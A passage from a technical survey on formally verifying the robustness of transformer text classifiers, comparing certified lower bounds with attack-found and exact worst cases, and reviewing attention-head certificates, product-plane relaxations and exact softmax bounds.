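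The lower bounds also have a problem. Zhang, Huang and colleagues call all their certificates sound, but the results above depend on an error term that they estimate from random samples and multiply by a safety factor. With an earlier factor of 1.5, PGD flipped two GPT-2 predictions that their method had certified. When they raised the factor to 2, the contradictions disappeared. That makes the certificates more plausible, but they are still estimates because the error term comes from samples.

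### What explains the transformer ratios

The gap that Shi and colleagues found must come from discreteness and relaxation slack. Search slack cannot contribute, because trying every word in the vocabulary gives the exact discrete radius for each position.

For the one-layer models, the ratio of the lower bound to the upper bound limits both the verifier's looseness and the effect of discreteness. On SST in L2, the lower bounds add up to 69% of the distances to real words. The continuous radii can't exceed those distances, so the verifier has proved at least 69% of the continuous radius overall, and at least 48% on Yelp. The split is much less clear for the three-layer Yelp model, where the lower bound averages 0.072 and the upper bound averages 1.090. If the continuous radius averages 0.1, the verifier has proved 72% of it and nearly all of the gap comes from discreteness. If the continuous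 radius averages 0.9, the verifier has proved 8% of it.

The steady upper bounds show only that the nearest label-changing *word* stays about equally far away as depth increases, so they don't establish why the ratio falls. A deeper model could still have more label changes at points between the words, and its continuous radius would then shrink along with the lower bound.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) provides better evidence. The older verifier has two equally good bounding planes for a product and always uses the same one. Liu and colleagues mix the two and adjust the mixture to raise the margin bound. They tested this on Yelp and SST with one word perturbed under the L1 norm, again without the division in layer normalization. The certified radii were almost the same as the older verifier's with one layer,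 but up to 3.6 times as large with six. In that best case, the older verifier had proved at most 28% of the continuous radius, so relaxation slack does become a serious problem in deep models.

Loose planes may not explain the whole gap. The 3.6-fold gain is a maximum from other, larger models, and even if it applied to every text in the three-layer Yelp experiment, it would raise the average L1 ratio only from 2% to 7%. The rest could come from relaxation slack that better planes don't remove, or from discreteness. A gradient attack on the same models and positions could help distinguish the two. If it found vector witnesses at an average L2 distance of about 0.1, that would show that most of the gap does not come from the verifier. If repeated attacks found nothing much closer than 1, that would suggest relaxation slack but would not prove it.

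## Checking a verifier against exact worst cases

If we divide a verifier's lower bound by the exact continuous radius for a text, any shortfall from 1 comes from the verifier. If we divide by the radius an attack finds instead, part of the shortfall may come from the attack. Computing the exact radius requires finding an adversarial example and proving that no closer one exists. So far, researchers can do this only for small models or restricted problems.

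### How far an attack can be off

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used exact answers to evaluate an attack. They took ten images of handwritten digits and, for each of the nine wrong labels, ran the Carlini–Wagner attack to find a nearby image with that label. They then used bisection to find the smallest distance at which such an image exists, running Reluplex, the solver described earlier, once for each trial distance. Each run either finds a closer adversarial example or proves that none exists within the trial distance. They stopped when the remaining interval was shorter than 0.001.

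Although their network had just three layers of 24 neurons, the solver finished only 38 of the 90 searches in the L-infinity norm. In those 38, the attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.042, while the nearest ones were at an average distance of 0.038. A perfect verifier would therefore have a tightness ratio of only about 90% against this attack. But in many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. Gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, and taking random steps first did not help much.

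The 38 finished searches are not a random sample. The attack's average distance over all 90 cases was 0.063, so the solver mostly finished on inputs that had a close adversarial example. A verifier's ratio on these inputs may not hold for more robust ones.

An attack's error matters less in a comparison between two models. Carlini and colleagues also tested a network with adversarial training, and both searches finished in 35 cases. The attack's average distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18 and the exact average from 0.039 to 0.165, so robustness improved slightly more than fourfold by either measure.

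### Enumeration and mixed-integer programming

The easiest exact method to program is to run the classifier on every permitted text, as TextVerifier does for small numbers of synonym swaps. This works for any architecture, but only when the perturbation set is finite and small. It could test a verifier that covers listed synonyms, such as the interval method of Jia and colleagues. A sentence with six replaceable words and five synonyms for each has 6^6 = 46,656 variants, including the original, and the smallest margin among them is the exact answer for the word-level problem. Part of the gap between that margin and the verifier's bound would still come from the discreteness of the word choices.

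For continuous perturbations, a solver can search the whole region if constraints describe the network exactly. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) did this for transformers in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, but they had to replace the softmax with sparsemax. Sparsemax subtracts a common threshold from all scores and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to 1. Scores of 0.6 and 0 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, whereas the softmax would give about 0.65 and 0.35. Scores of 2 and 0 give exactly 1 and 0, whereas the softmax would give about 0.88 and 0.12.

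Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so linear constraints can describe it using binary variables that record the order of the scores and which of them receive weight. But *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) points out that sparsemax attention still multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, all of which may vary. The result is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. The solver uses branch-and-bound to find the nearest input with a wrong label.

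The models were tiny, and they used ten time steps of 14 measurements each, not text, to predict whether a car was about to leave its lane. The verified transformer had one layer with two attention heads, and its layer normalization left out the division. Only the last time step could change. Even so, the optimization program had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints, and without acceleration the solver took an average of 2,367 seconds on five test inputs.

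Liao and colleagues cut this to 223 seconds by computing tighter ranges for the sparsemax weights in advance and by searching outward in shells, first up to a distance of 0.01, then from 0.01 to 0.02, and so on. Each empty shell raises the proven lower bound, so a search that runs out of time still returns a bound. In a later comparison on 60 inputs, they report the lower bound for the searches that took more than an hour. A researcher using these figures to grade a verifier would have to leave out those inputs or mark them as unfinished, since a lower bound isn't an exact radius.

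Liao and colleagues used their exact radii to compare architectures rather than verifiers. The transformer had the larger radius on 26 inputs, a similar-sized network without attention had the larger radius on 32, and the two tied on two. To measure a verifier's tightness, one could run linear bound propagation on the same sparsemax transformer and divide the resulting radii by the exact ones. This would test how well the verifier handles products but not softmax, which the model doesn't use. Liu and colleagues judge the exact method less scalable than relaxations.

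### Exact answers for a single attention head

Ataei keeps the softmax and gives up the rest of the network. The problem concerns one attention head that reads at one position, the query. Each word j that the head attends to has a score s_j and a value h_j, where h_j is the word's contribution measured along a chosen direction. The head's output along that direction is a weighted average,

φ = Σ e^(s_j) h_j / Σ e^(s_j).

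The word vectors vary within given sets, and the exact worst case p* is the largest value φ can reach. A certificate is a proven upper bound r on φ, and its gap is r − p*. This setup has no label and no radius to find. The perturbation applies after layer normalization, to the vectors the head receives, so the certificate doesn't have to bound the division by the standard deviation.

The NP-hardness noted earlier, for a query and a key that both vary within boxes, comes from the score, which is the product of the two. If two words have values 1 and 0 and the second score is fixed at 0, the output rises with the first score, so the worst case is the largest possible first score. Suppose the coordinates of the query and the key each range from −1 to 1. If the query is fixed, each key coordinate has a known coefficient, and we maximize the score by setting the coordinate to 1 if its coefficient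 is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the query varies too, the coefficients change with it, and the best sign for one query coordinate depends on the signs of the others. With d query coordinates, there are 2^d sign patterns. Ataei shows that these choices can encode maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

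Approximation is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within 1/200 of the output's range once the score can vary over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. Both results are for boxes. With balls instead, the two-word problem above is easy, and the complexity with more words or varying values is open. Sorting finds the exact worst case if the scores vary independently within known ranges, as *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) also shows, so the softmax alone does not make the problem hard.

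With a fixed query, each score depends on only one varying word, and the problem splits into independent parts. The output can reach a level λ exactly when some choice of words makes

Σ e^(s_j) (h_j − λ)

zero or more. Each term involves one word, so we can maximize the terms separately and add up the results. The total falls as λ rises, and bisection finds the λ at which it reaches zero. This λ is p*, and the words that maximize the terms form a witness.

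Suppose one word is fixed, with score 0 and value 0, and another has two possible versions. The first version has score 0 and value 1, which gives an output of 0.5. The second has score 1 and value 0.8, which gives about 0.585. At λ = 0.585, the fixed word contributes −0.585, the first version 0.415, and the second e × 0.215, or about 0.585. The largest total is about zero, so the worst case is about 0.585. With 100 words that have two versions each, there would be 2^100 combinations, but each bisection step would compare only 200 terms.

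The same method works when every word, including the query, has a list of substitutes. The program solves the fixed-query problem once for each version of the query and takes the largest result. When the allowed changes form a ball instead, the possible pairs of score and value for each word fill an ellipse, and finding the best point on its edge is a small algebra problem. On GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, an exact solution took a median of 0.13 seconds.

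### First-order and second-order certificates

Exact answers also make it possible to measure how the gap changes with the perturbation radius ρ. A certificate is first-order if its gap shrinks at least in proportion to ρ, and second-order if its gap shrinks at least in proportion to ρ². For small perturbations, the output moves in proportion to ρ. A first-order certificate can therefore overestimate this movement by the same percentage however small ρ becomes, while a second-order certificate's percentage error goes to zero.

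Ataei's first-order certificate computes a range for each attention weight and a maximum for each value, then puts as much weight as the ranges allow on the words with the highest values. It loses accuracy because it bounds weights and values separately. In one of Ataei's examples, shifted here by a constant, one word has score t/2 and value 1 − 2t, and a second has score and value 0. A lower t raises the first word's value but lowers its weight. The certificate combines the first word's highest value with its highest weight, although no t gives both.

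| ρ (largest change in t) | Exact worst case | Certificate | Gap | Gap relative to the output's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.030 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0.5087 | 0.5113 | 0.0026 | 15% |

A tenfold smaller radius shrinks the gap about twelvefold but hardly changes the relative gap, because the output's range shrinks too.

The second-order certificate treats each product of a weight and a change in a word's vector as a separate variable. To link the weights to the values, it arranges these products in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a property that products of real quantities always have. It bounds the exponential in the softmax exactly from below and by a straight chord from above. Halving the range of scores reduces the distance between the chord and the curve to roughly a quarter. Ataei proves that the gap of the whole certificate is at most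 a constant times ρ² for small ρ, and gives a two-word example in which the gap shrinks no faster.

The order also determines how far a certificate remains useful. Halving the acceptable error halves the guaranteed radius of a first-order certificate, but reduces that of a second-order certificate only by a factor of about 1.4.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short sentences. In the main comparison, the head attends from the fifth token (a word or part of one) to that token and the four before it. Each varying token's vector moves within an L2 ball whose radius is a fixed fraction, called the relative radius, of the vector's length. Ataei measured the output along the direction of the head's original output. Each row below covers 720 cases, one for each head and sentence, and gives median gaps as a percentage of the output's range. Alpha-CROWN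 is the version of CROWN that optimizes the slopes of its bounding lines.

| Query | Relative radius | CROWN | Alpha-CROWN | First-order certificate | Second-order certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.002 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.39% |
| Fixed | 0.005 | 5.3% | 4.2% | 18.1% | 1.0% |
| Fixed | 0.01 | 11.3% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 2.2% |
| Fixed | 0.02 | 25.5% | 19.9% | 21.5% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.001 | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.5% | 0.93% |
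| Varying | 0.002 | 18.6% | 15.9% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| Varying | 0.005 | 63.6% | 52.7% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.01 | 217% | 172% | 26.9% | 9.8% |

The fixed-query gaps follow the theory closely. Between relative radii of 0.002 and 0.005, the absolute gap of the second-order certificate grows as the radius to the power 2.04, and that of the first-order certificate as the power 1.04. Some gaps are well above the median, however. At a relative radius of 0.02, the worst gap of the second-order certificate was 28%, and only 15% of cases had a gap of 1% or less.

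The second-order certificate was tighter than both versions of CROWN in all 5,760 cases, typically by a factor of four to twenty. With a fixed query, CROWN's gap also grew roughly as the square of the radius, so the two methods differed there by a roughly constant factor, though no theorem guarantees this growth rate for CROWN. At the largest radii, CROWN was looser than even the first-order certificate, whose relative gap was large but grew slowly. Interval bound propagation was useless throughout, with median gaps between 5.7 and 19 times the output's range.

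The second-order certificate gives a tighter bound but takes far more time. It took a median of 10 seconds per case with a fixed query and 22 with a varying one, while CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds and alpha-CROWN 0.2 to 0.7. With a varying query at the thirteenth token, the certificate took 382 seconds.

Only the fixed-query rows use an exact reference. For the varying query, Ataei compares each bound with the largest output that a local search found, so the true gaps may be smaller than the table shows. This search is an attack, and it is probably a very good one, because with a fixed query it found the exact worst case, to within a billionth of the spread of the values, in all 2,880 cases. Checking this required the exact solver. The result makes the varying-query figures more credible, but it doesn't prove them, because the varying-query problem is harder.

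Comparing bounds with known outputs can also reveal false certificates. In 230 of 60,154 problems from a preliminary run on small artificial heads, the solver's answer was lower than an output that some input reaches, by up to 0.00066. The solver stops slightly short of the optimum, so its answer may not be an upper bound. Ataei therefore computes a separate bound that is valid however inaccurate the solver's solution is, and adds an allowance for rounding, but concedes that this allowance falls short of a rigorous proof in interval arithmetic.

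### The cost of bounding one operation at a time

Ataei also offers an explanation for why linear bound propagation gives loose bounds. The verifier bounds each nonlinear operation separately and then adds up the bounds, which amounts to assuming that every operation reaches its worst case at once. The true worst case has to come from a single input, which may not push every operation to its worst case.

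The function δ_1² + δ_2² has a maximum of ρ² on a disc of radius ρ, which it reaches everywhere on the edge. A verifier that bounds the two squares separately uses only the fact that each coordinate lies between −ρ and ρ. It bounds each square by ρ² and the sum by 2ρ², twice the true maximum.

Changing the slopes of the two lines can't tighten the bound. Any straight line above x² on this range must be at least ρ² at both ends. Its value at the centre is the average of its values at the ends, so it is at least ρ² there too. Tilting the line only raises it at the centre, because the lower end must still reach ρ². At the original input, both coordinates are at the centre of their ranges, so the two lines add up to at least 2ρ².

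For a general sum of squares, write the function as ½ δᵀQδ, where the matrix Q collects the curvature of all the operations. Over a ball of radius ρ, the true maximum is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of Q, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. Bounding one operation at a time gives at least ½ρ² times the trace of Q, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues. The verifier therefore overestimates by at least

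trace(Q) / largest eigenvalue of Q.

In the example, Q has eigenvalues 2 and 2, so the factor is 4/2 = 2. For 3δ_1² + δ_2², it falls to 8/6, or about 1.33, because one direction dominates. If both squares depend on the same coordinate, the factor is 1 and no tightness is lost. The variance in layer normalization is a sum of many squares in different directions. For GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 numbers, the factor is 767.

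The factor depends on the shape of the perturbation set. If δ_1 and δ_2 range over a square instead of a disc, both reach ρ at the same corner, so the true maximum is 2ρ² and the separate bounds are exact. The separate bounds can become loose again if the operations act along other directions. The sum (δ_1 + δ_2)² + (δ_1 − δ_2)² equals 2δ_1² + 2δ_2² and is at most 4ρ² on the square, but each of its two terms can reach 4ρ² on its own, so bounding them separately gives 8ρ².

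The argument applies to functions whose value and slope are both zero at the original input, such as what remains of a layer's output after subtracting its linear approximation. An attention head's output also has a linear part, which can make the loss small by comparison. For example, the true maximum of 10δ_1 + δ_1² + δ_2² on a disc of radius 0.1 is 1.01, and the separate bounds give 1.02, so a twofold loss on the squares becomes an error of about 1% in the total. Ataei therefore presents the effect as a plausible explanation of the head-level results in the table and does not claim that it follows from the theorem.

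The choice of slope can still matter in other networks. The theorem assumes smooth operations, so it does not cover the ReLU network from the section on lower bounds, where a better slope raised the certified radius from 0.5 to 0.89. In a network with several smooth layers, the slopes chosen in later layers change the weight given to earlier operations, and the loss is independent of those slopes only in the limit of small perturbations. Splitting the region can also tighten the bound. On the quarter of the disc where both coordinates are positive, x² lies below the line ρx, so the bound on the sum falls from 2ρ² to about 1.41ρ².

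Ataei tested the prediction on the nonlinear remainder of GPT-2 blocks, with one token perturbed by up to 0.2% of its length. The median predicted looseness across 132 cases was 140. The ratio of trace to eigenvalue accounted for a factor of about 11. Most of the rest arose because terms with opposite signs could not cancel and because the two factors of a product did not peak together. On the 96 cases with the smallest perturbations, CROWN's bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted sum of separate maxima, and predicted and actual looseness had a rank correlation of 0.98. Extra optimization also made almost no difference on the single heads. Between 20 and 500 rounds of slope adjustment, alpha-CROWN's median gap relative to the second-order certificate's changed by less than 0.1%.

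### From one head to a whole classifier

A classifier's safe radius can have a loose bound even when the bound on every head is tight. Suppose one head adds δ to the margin and another subtracts δ, where δ can be anywhere between −ρ and ρ. The two changes cancel, so the margin stays the same and the safe radius is infinite. But the exact worst case for each head is a drop of ρ, so a verifier that adds these worst cases bounds the total drop at 2ρ. The bound is loose because the verifier takes the worst case separately for each head, just as bounds loosen when it is taken separately for each operation.

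The perturbation set is also different. A user wants to know what happens when a word's embedding changes, while Ataei perturbs the normalized vectors that enter a head. For heads beyond the first layer, the user would first need to prove how far those vectors can move. The vectors also move together because they all depend on the same changed word, so independent balls around them include combinations that no text produces.

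A fixed query makes exact answers possible, but the query is rarely fixed beyond the first layer. If an early word in a sentence changes, GPT-2's first layer passes the change on to every later position. A second-layer head's query at any of those positions can then vary, even though the word there hasn't changed.

The experiments also involve no classification, and the changes are small, at most 2% of a token's length in the comparison with exact answers. The experiments show how much accuracy a verifier loses inside one component. To measure directly how tight a lower bound on the safe radius is, a researcher needs the exact radius of a complete classifier. For transformers with continuous perturbations, Liao and colleagues obtained that radius only for a network of about 1,600 neurons.

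## Comparing verifiers on the same model

Exact radii are available only for very small transformers, so researchers usually judge a new verifier by comparing it with an older one on the same classifier. This shows which lower bound is tighter, but not how far the tighter bound is from the exact radius.

### A fair protocol

A fair comparison between a new verifier and an older one requires rerunning the older one on the same model instead of reusing its published radius. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) took the verifier of Shi and colleagues as their baseline and trained transformers of similar design on the same two datasets, Yelp and SST. On their three-layer Yelp model, the baseline certified an average L2 radius of 0.130, while Shi and colleagues had reported 0.072. With one layer, the baseline certified 0.307,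 while Shi and colleagues had reported 0.483. The bounding method was the same, so the differences probably come from the trained weights and the choice of sentences and positions. The best new verifier certified 0.142 on the three-layer model, which is 9% more than the baseline on the same model but almost twice the radius Shi and colleagues reported.

A fair comparison therefore fixes everything except the verifier:

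1. Load the same trained weights into every verifier, with the same form of layer normalization.
2. Choose the sentences and word positions before any verifier runs, and keep all of them in the results.
3. Use the same norm and, if several words change, the same kind of ball (one per word or one for all of them jointly).
4. Search for the radius from the same starting interval and with the same number of steps.
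5. Give every verifier the same time limit on comparable hardware, and count a run that exceeds it as a failure.
6. Save the radius for each sentence and position, so that the verifiers can be compared input by input.

The number of search steps matters when gains are small. Liu and colleagues start their search at a radius of 0.01 and double it until the verifier fails. For a certified radius of 2.86, this takes ten runs and leaves an interval from 2.56 to 5.12. Five bisection steps then narrow it to a width of 0.08. Huang and colleagues report one gain from 2.859 to 2.868, which such a search could easily miss on a single input. They also use about 15 runs per input, though their search may start closer to the final radius.

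Running every verifier on identical hardware can be unfair, because some need a graphics processor and others need many ordinary processor cores. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which each team picks one of three cloud machines that cost about the same. The organizers also measure each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and adjust the time limits accordingly.

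### How the usual scores can reverse a ranking

The average certified radius gives the most weight to inputs with large radii. On a one-layer SST model in L1, Huang and colleagues' best verifier has a slightly higher average than the baseline, 2.868 against 2.859. But the baseline certifies the strictly largest radius on 22 of the 50 inputs, and the new verifier does so on 21. The new verifier's total gain on inputs where its radius is larger than the baseline's must therefore exceed its total loss on inputs where its radius is smaller.

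Which of two verifiers certifies more inputs can depend on the perturbation radius, so a comparison at a single radius can mislead. Rezazadeh and Davoodi compared their verifier, Vertex-CROWN, with alpha-CROWN on a small image classifier with attention. At a perturbation of 0.03 per pixel, alpha-CROWN certified 41.0% of the images and Vertex-CROWN certified 33.7%. At 0.05, alpha-CROWN certified 6.7% and Vertex-CROWN certified 16.3%.

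Counting certificates also discards information about the size of the margins. In another test, with 24 trials, Vertex-CROWN certified four inputs that alpha-CROWN missed and missed one that alpha-CROWN certified. That split could easily be chance, but Vertex-CROWN also proved a higher margin on 21 of the 24 trials, which is strong evidence that it is tighter in that setting.

Some papers report the width of the range that the verifier computes for each neuron or output. A narrower range is tighter, but a robustness proof depends only on whether the lower end of the margin's range is above zero. If one verifier proves that the margin lies between −0.1 and 2 and another proves that it lies between 0.1 and 5, only the second certifies the input, although its range is more than twice as wide.

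Run time can change a ranking because some verifiers improve their bounds gradually. Liu and colleagues plot the margin that their optimizing verifier proves for one Yelp input over 1,000 steps. The margin becomes positive after about 100 steps and exceeds the baseline's after about 600. With a limit of 500 steps, the baseline would have the larger margin, although both verifiers would certify the input.

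### Zonotopes and better softmax bounds, 2021 to 2024

After Shi and colleagues' work, *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier that, like Cert-RNN, uses zonotopes. The noise terms of an ordinary zonotope vary independently, which suits an L-infinity ball. DeepT adds noise terms with a joint L1 or L2 limit, so it can represent L1 and L2 balls without first enclosing them in a box. Huang and colleagues consider it much faster than backward propagation but no tighter.

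Shi and colleagues bounded the softmax one operation at a time, and two later methods tightened those bounds. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) bounds each softmax weight as a whole, with a convex function from below and a concave function from above. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) derives linear bounds for functions of several variables, including the softmax.

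### Why the tightest product bound may not be the best one

For a product xy, Shi and colleagues chose the planes that minimize the volume between plane and surface. Dividing that volume by the area of the rectangle gives what Huang and colleagues call the mean gap, the average distance between the plane and the true product. The plane with the smallest mean gap is the best choice if all points of the rectangle matter equally. But a robustness proof depends on the input with the lowest margin, so the gap at that input matters more than the average.

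Take x and y in [1, 3] again. The plane x + y − 1 used earlier has a mirror image, 3x + 3y − 9, which is also a valid lower bound. The average of the two is 2x + 2y − 5. All three planes have a mean gap of exactly 1, the smallest possible for a plane. Now suppose the margin of a classifier is

6 + xy − 2x − 2y.

The margin's true minimum is 1, at x = 1 and y = 3. Replacing xy with the first plane gives a margin bound of 5 − x − y, which falls to −1. The mirror-image plane gives x + y − 3, which also falls to −1. With the averaged plane, the x and y terms cancel and the bound is exactly 1. So only one of the three equally good planes leads to a proof, and which one does depends on the rest of the formula.

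In a transformer, the rest of the formula includes thousands of other products and relaxations, and nobody knows the worst input in advance. Huang and colleagues therefore leave the choice of plane open and let an optimizer make it for each verification task:

1. Give every product in the attention layers an adjustable plane, with parameters that always yield a valid bound.
2. Propagate the bounds back to the input and compute the lower bound on the margin.
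3. Compute how this bound changes with each parameter, and adjust all parameters by gradient descent to raise it.
4. Stop with a proof if the bound becomes positive.

They tried two families of planes. The interpolated family contains all mixtures of a plane and its mirror image. Every mixture has the same mean gap as the planes it combines, so the criterion of Shi and colleagues can't choose between them. The other family starts from a curved lower bound, which for this example is

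(x + y − 2)²/2 + 1.

The curved lower bound equals xy at all four corners of the rectangle and has a mean gap of 2/3, smaller than any plane can achieve. Linear propagation can't use a curved bound, so the verifier replaces it with a tangent plane whose point of contact is adjustable. Any such plane stays below the curved bound, so it is also a valid lower bound.

The curved bound has a smaller mean gap, but it loses this advantage when the verifier replaces it with a plane. The tangent plane at the centre is 2x + 2y − 5, which also belongs to the interpolated family. The tangent plane with the same slopes as x + y − 1 is x + y − 1.5, which is 0.5 lower everywhere. In general, an interpolated plane is at least as high as the tangent plane with the same slopes, so the tangent family's only advantage is a wider choice of slopes.

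Huang and colleagues tested both on models with one to three layers, four attention heads and hidden vectors of 256 numbers. They perturbed one word at a time in 20 sentences per dataset, which gave 60 inputs for Yelp and 50 for SST. The table shows average certified radii, and the last column compares the interpolated family with the baseline.

| Dataset | Layers | Norm | Baseline | Tangent | Interpolated | Gain |
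|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | L1 | 1.156 | 1.229 | 1.275 | 10.3% |
| Yelp | 1 | L2 | 0.307 | 0.318 | 0.323 | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 2 | L1 | 1.081 | 1.078 | 1.141 | 5.6% |
| Yelp | 2 | L2 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.221 | 4.9% |
| Yelp | 3 | L1 | 0.653 | 0.684 | 0.715 | 9.5% |
| Yelp | 3 | L2 | 0.130 | 0.136 | 0.142 | 8.8% |
| SST | 1 | L1 | 2.859 | 2.621 | 2.868 | 0.3% |
| SST | 1 | L2 | 0.466 | 0.431 | 0.468 | 0.5% |
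| SST | 2 | L1 | 2.056 | 2.094 | 2.124 | 3.3% |
| SST | 2 | L2 | 0.329 | 0.335 | 0.336 | 2.2% |
| SST | 3 | L1 | 1.505 | 1.525 | 1.554 | 3.2% |
| SST | 3 | L2 | 0.271 | 0.273 | 0.279 | 3.0% |

The interpolated family has the highest average in every row, and the gains in L-infinity are similar. The tangent family does worse than the baseline on the one-layer SST model. In theory, the interpolated family should never do worse than the baseline, because it includes the baseline's planes, but gradient descent doesn't always find the best parameters.

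Huang and colleagues claim in their introduction that the method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot verify. The experiments support only the weaker claim that at least one of the two new versions certifies a larger radius than the baseline in over 85% of the comparisons. One of the win counts behind this figure is impossible because it gives the interpolated family 54 wins on 50 inputs (SST, two layers, L1), but the total stays just above 85% when that count is capped at 50.

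In a separate test, Huang and colleagues set the optimizer to narrow the ranges of the attention products instead of raising the margin. The ranges became narrower than the baseline's, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. However, the test used an L2 radius of 0.3, more than twice the average radius that any method certified on the three-layer Yelp model, so the narrower ranges are weak evidence about whether the certified radius would grow.

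For a three-layer model, one run at a fixed radius takes up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 for the baseline. With 15 runs per input, that is up to 25 minutes instead of about 5. Huang and colleagues report no attack distances or exact radii, so their results don't show how large the remaining gap is. If the 8.8% gain carried over to the three-layer Yelp model of Shi and colleagues, the ratio of the average lower bound to the average upper bound would rise from 6.6% to 7.2%.

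### Choosing between the planes with a ReLU

Liu and colleagues arrived at the same interpolated planes by another route. The higher of two lower bounds a and b is always a valid lower bound, and a ReLU can express it:

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

This bound, a + ReLU(b − a), has a kink, so linear propagation can't use it directly. But verifiers already use linear lower bounds for ReLU. Replacing ReLU(b − a) with α(b − a), where α is between 0 and 1, gives (1 − α)a + αb, a mixture of the two planes. Setting α = 0 gives the baseline, and α = 1 gives its mirror image. The same construction works for upper bounds, so existing methods for choosing ReLU slopes also apply to products.

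Their verifier, BuFFeT, comes in two versions. The rule-based version computes the range of b − a and applies the area rule described earlier for ReLUs, so α is 1 if the range extends further above zero and 0 if it extends further below. For x and y in [1, 3], b − a is 2x + 2y − 8, which ranges from −4 to 4. This range is symmetric, so the rule doesn't determine α. The formula printed by Liu and colleagues gives a symmetric range for every rectangle if it uses the same ranges for the two factors that define the planes. The rule determines α only if the verifier has extra information. For example, if the verifier can prove that x + y is at least 3, the range becomes −2 to 4 and the rule sets α to 1, which selects the mirror image.

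The optimizing version adjusts every α with Adam, a standard optimizer for training neural networks, until the margin bound becomes positive. It is very close to Huang and colleagues' interpolated version, which uses the same planes and a similar objective.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, five for each dataset. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, eight attention heads and a hidden size of 512. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. They ran 140 verification tasks on each model, perturbing one word per task, and measured the perturbation in the L1 norm. The baseline was again the verifier of Shi and colleagues.

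With six layers, the optimizing version produced the 3.6-fold gain mentioned earlier, and the rule-based version gained up to 1.8-fold. Neither gained much with one layer. On TinyBERT the largest improvement was about 2.7-fold. The optimizing version did worse than the baseline on only one input. The rule-based version did worse on a few, which is expected because the area rule ignores the rest of the network.

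These factors look far better than the 0.3% to 10% of Huang and colleagues, although the planes are the same. This is partly because Liu and colleagues quote maxima over many inputs, while Huang and colleagues quote averages. Greater depth probably explains much of the rest, since looser ranges in early layers widen all later ones. Neither group ran the other's verifier, so we can't say which optimizer works better.

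The rule-based version takes 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as the baseline, and the optimizing version takes 33.5 to 96.9 times as long. On the six-layer SST model, finding one radius takes an average of 11 seconds with the baseline, 13 seconds with the rule-based version, and 974 seconds (about 16 minutes) with the optimizing version. The rule-based version may be the better choice for checking many texts.

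Liu and colleagues also compared their method with the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues on the three-layer SST model, this time measuring the proved margin at a fixed radius. The softmax bounds raised the margin by an average of 1.18% over the baseline, optimized planes by 0.46%, and both together by 1.61%. The two gains hardly overlap, and the softmax seems to be the larger source of slack on this model. However, the percentages depend on the chosen radius. At a very small radius, the proved margin is almost the margin of the original text, so no verifier can improve it much. The averages also give the most weight to inputs whose baseline margin is close to zero, because each gain is divided by that margin.

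Like Huang and colleagues, they report no upper bounds or exact radii.

### Solving the softmax exactly

Rezazadeh and Davoodi work on the softmax and remove its relaxation altogether. By the time a verifier reaches a softmax, it has computed a range for each attention score. Back-substitution also supplies a coefficient for each attention weight, which describes how that weight affects the margin. The verifier needs the lowest possible value of

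Σ c_j e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_j),

where the c_j are the coefficients and each score s_j can take any value in its range. Earlier methods bound the softmax first and apply the coefficients afterwards. Vertex-Softmax minimizes the whole expression at once:

1. Sort the words by coefficient, from lowest to highest.
2. Set every score to the bottom of its range and compute the expression.
3. Move the scores to the top of their ranges one at a time, in sorted order, and compute the expression after each move.
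4. Return the lowest result.

The method checks only the ends of each score's range because, with all other scores fixed, the expression only rises or only falls as one score grows. It sorts the words by coefficient because the minimum puts as much weight as possible on words with low coefficients. Suppose three words have coefficients 0, 1 and 2, and each score ranges from −1 to 1. Setting the scores of the first 0, 1, 2 or 3 words to 1 and the rest to −1 gives 1, 0.320, 0.595 and 1, so the exact minimum is 0.320. For 128 words, the method checks 129 combinations instead of 2^128.

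No verifier that uses only the coefficients and the separate score ranges can prove a tighter bound than Vertex-Softmax, but one that also uses the relationship between the scores sometimes can. Suppose two words have coefficients 0 and 1, and the perturbation always moves both scores by the same amount, keeping them equal. Each weight is then 0.5, and so is the expression. If both scores range from −1 to 1, Vertex-Softmax returns a lower bound of 0.119, because it allows one score to be 1 while the other is −1. A method that first subtracts one score from the other would get a difference of zero and return exactly 0.5. A bound that is exact for one operation can therefore be looser than one that tracks dependencies between operations.

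Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested Vertex-Softmax against the bounds of Wei and colleagues and against GaLileo on artificial attention problems. They wrote their own version of GaLileo because its code isn't public. They also ran attacks to measure the difference between the lowest margin an attack reached and the margin each method proved. Each row covers 600 trials.

| Words | Softmax bound | Certified | Proved margin | Gap to attack | Seconds |
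|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Wei and colleagues | 12.8% | −0.270 | 0.525 | 0.11 |
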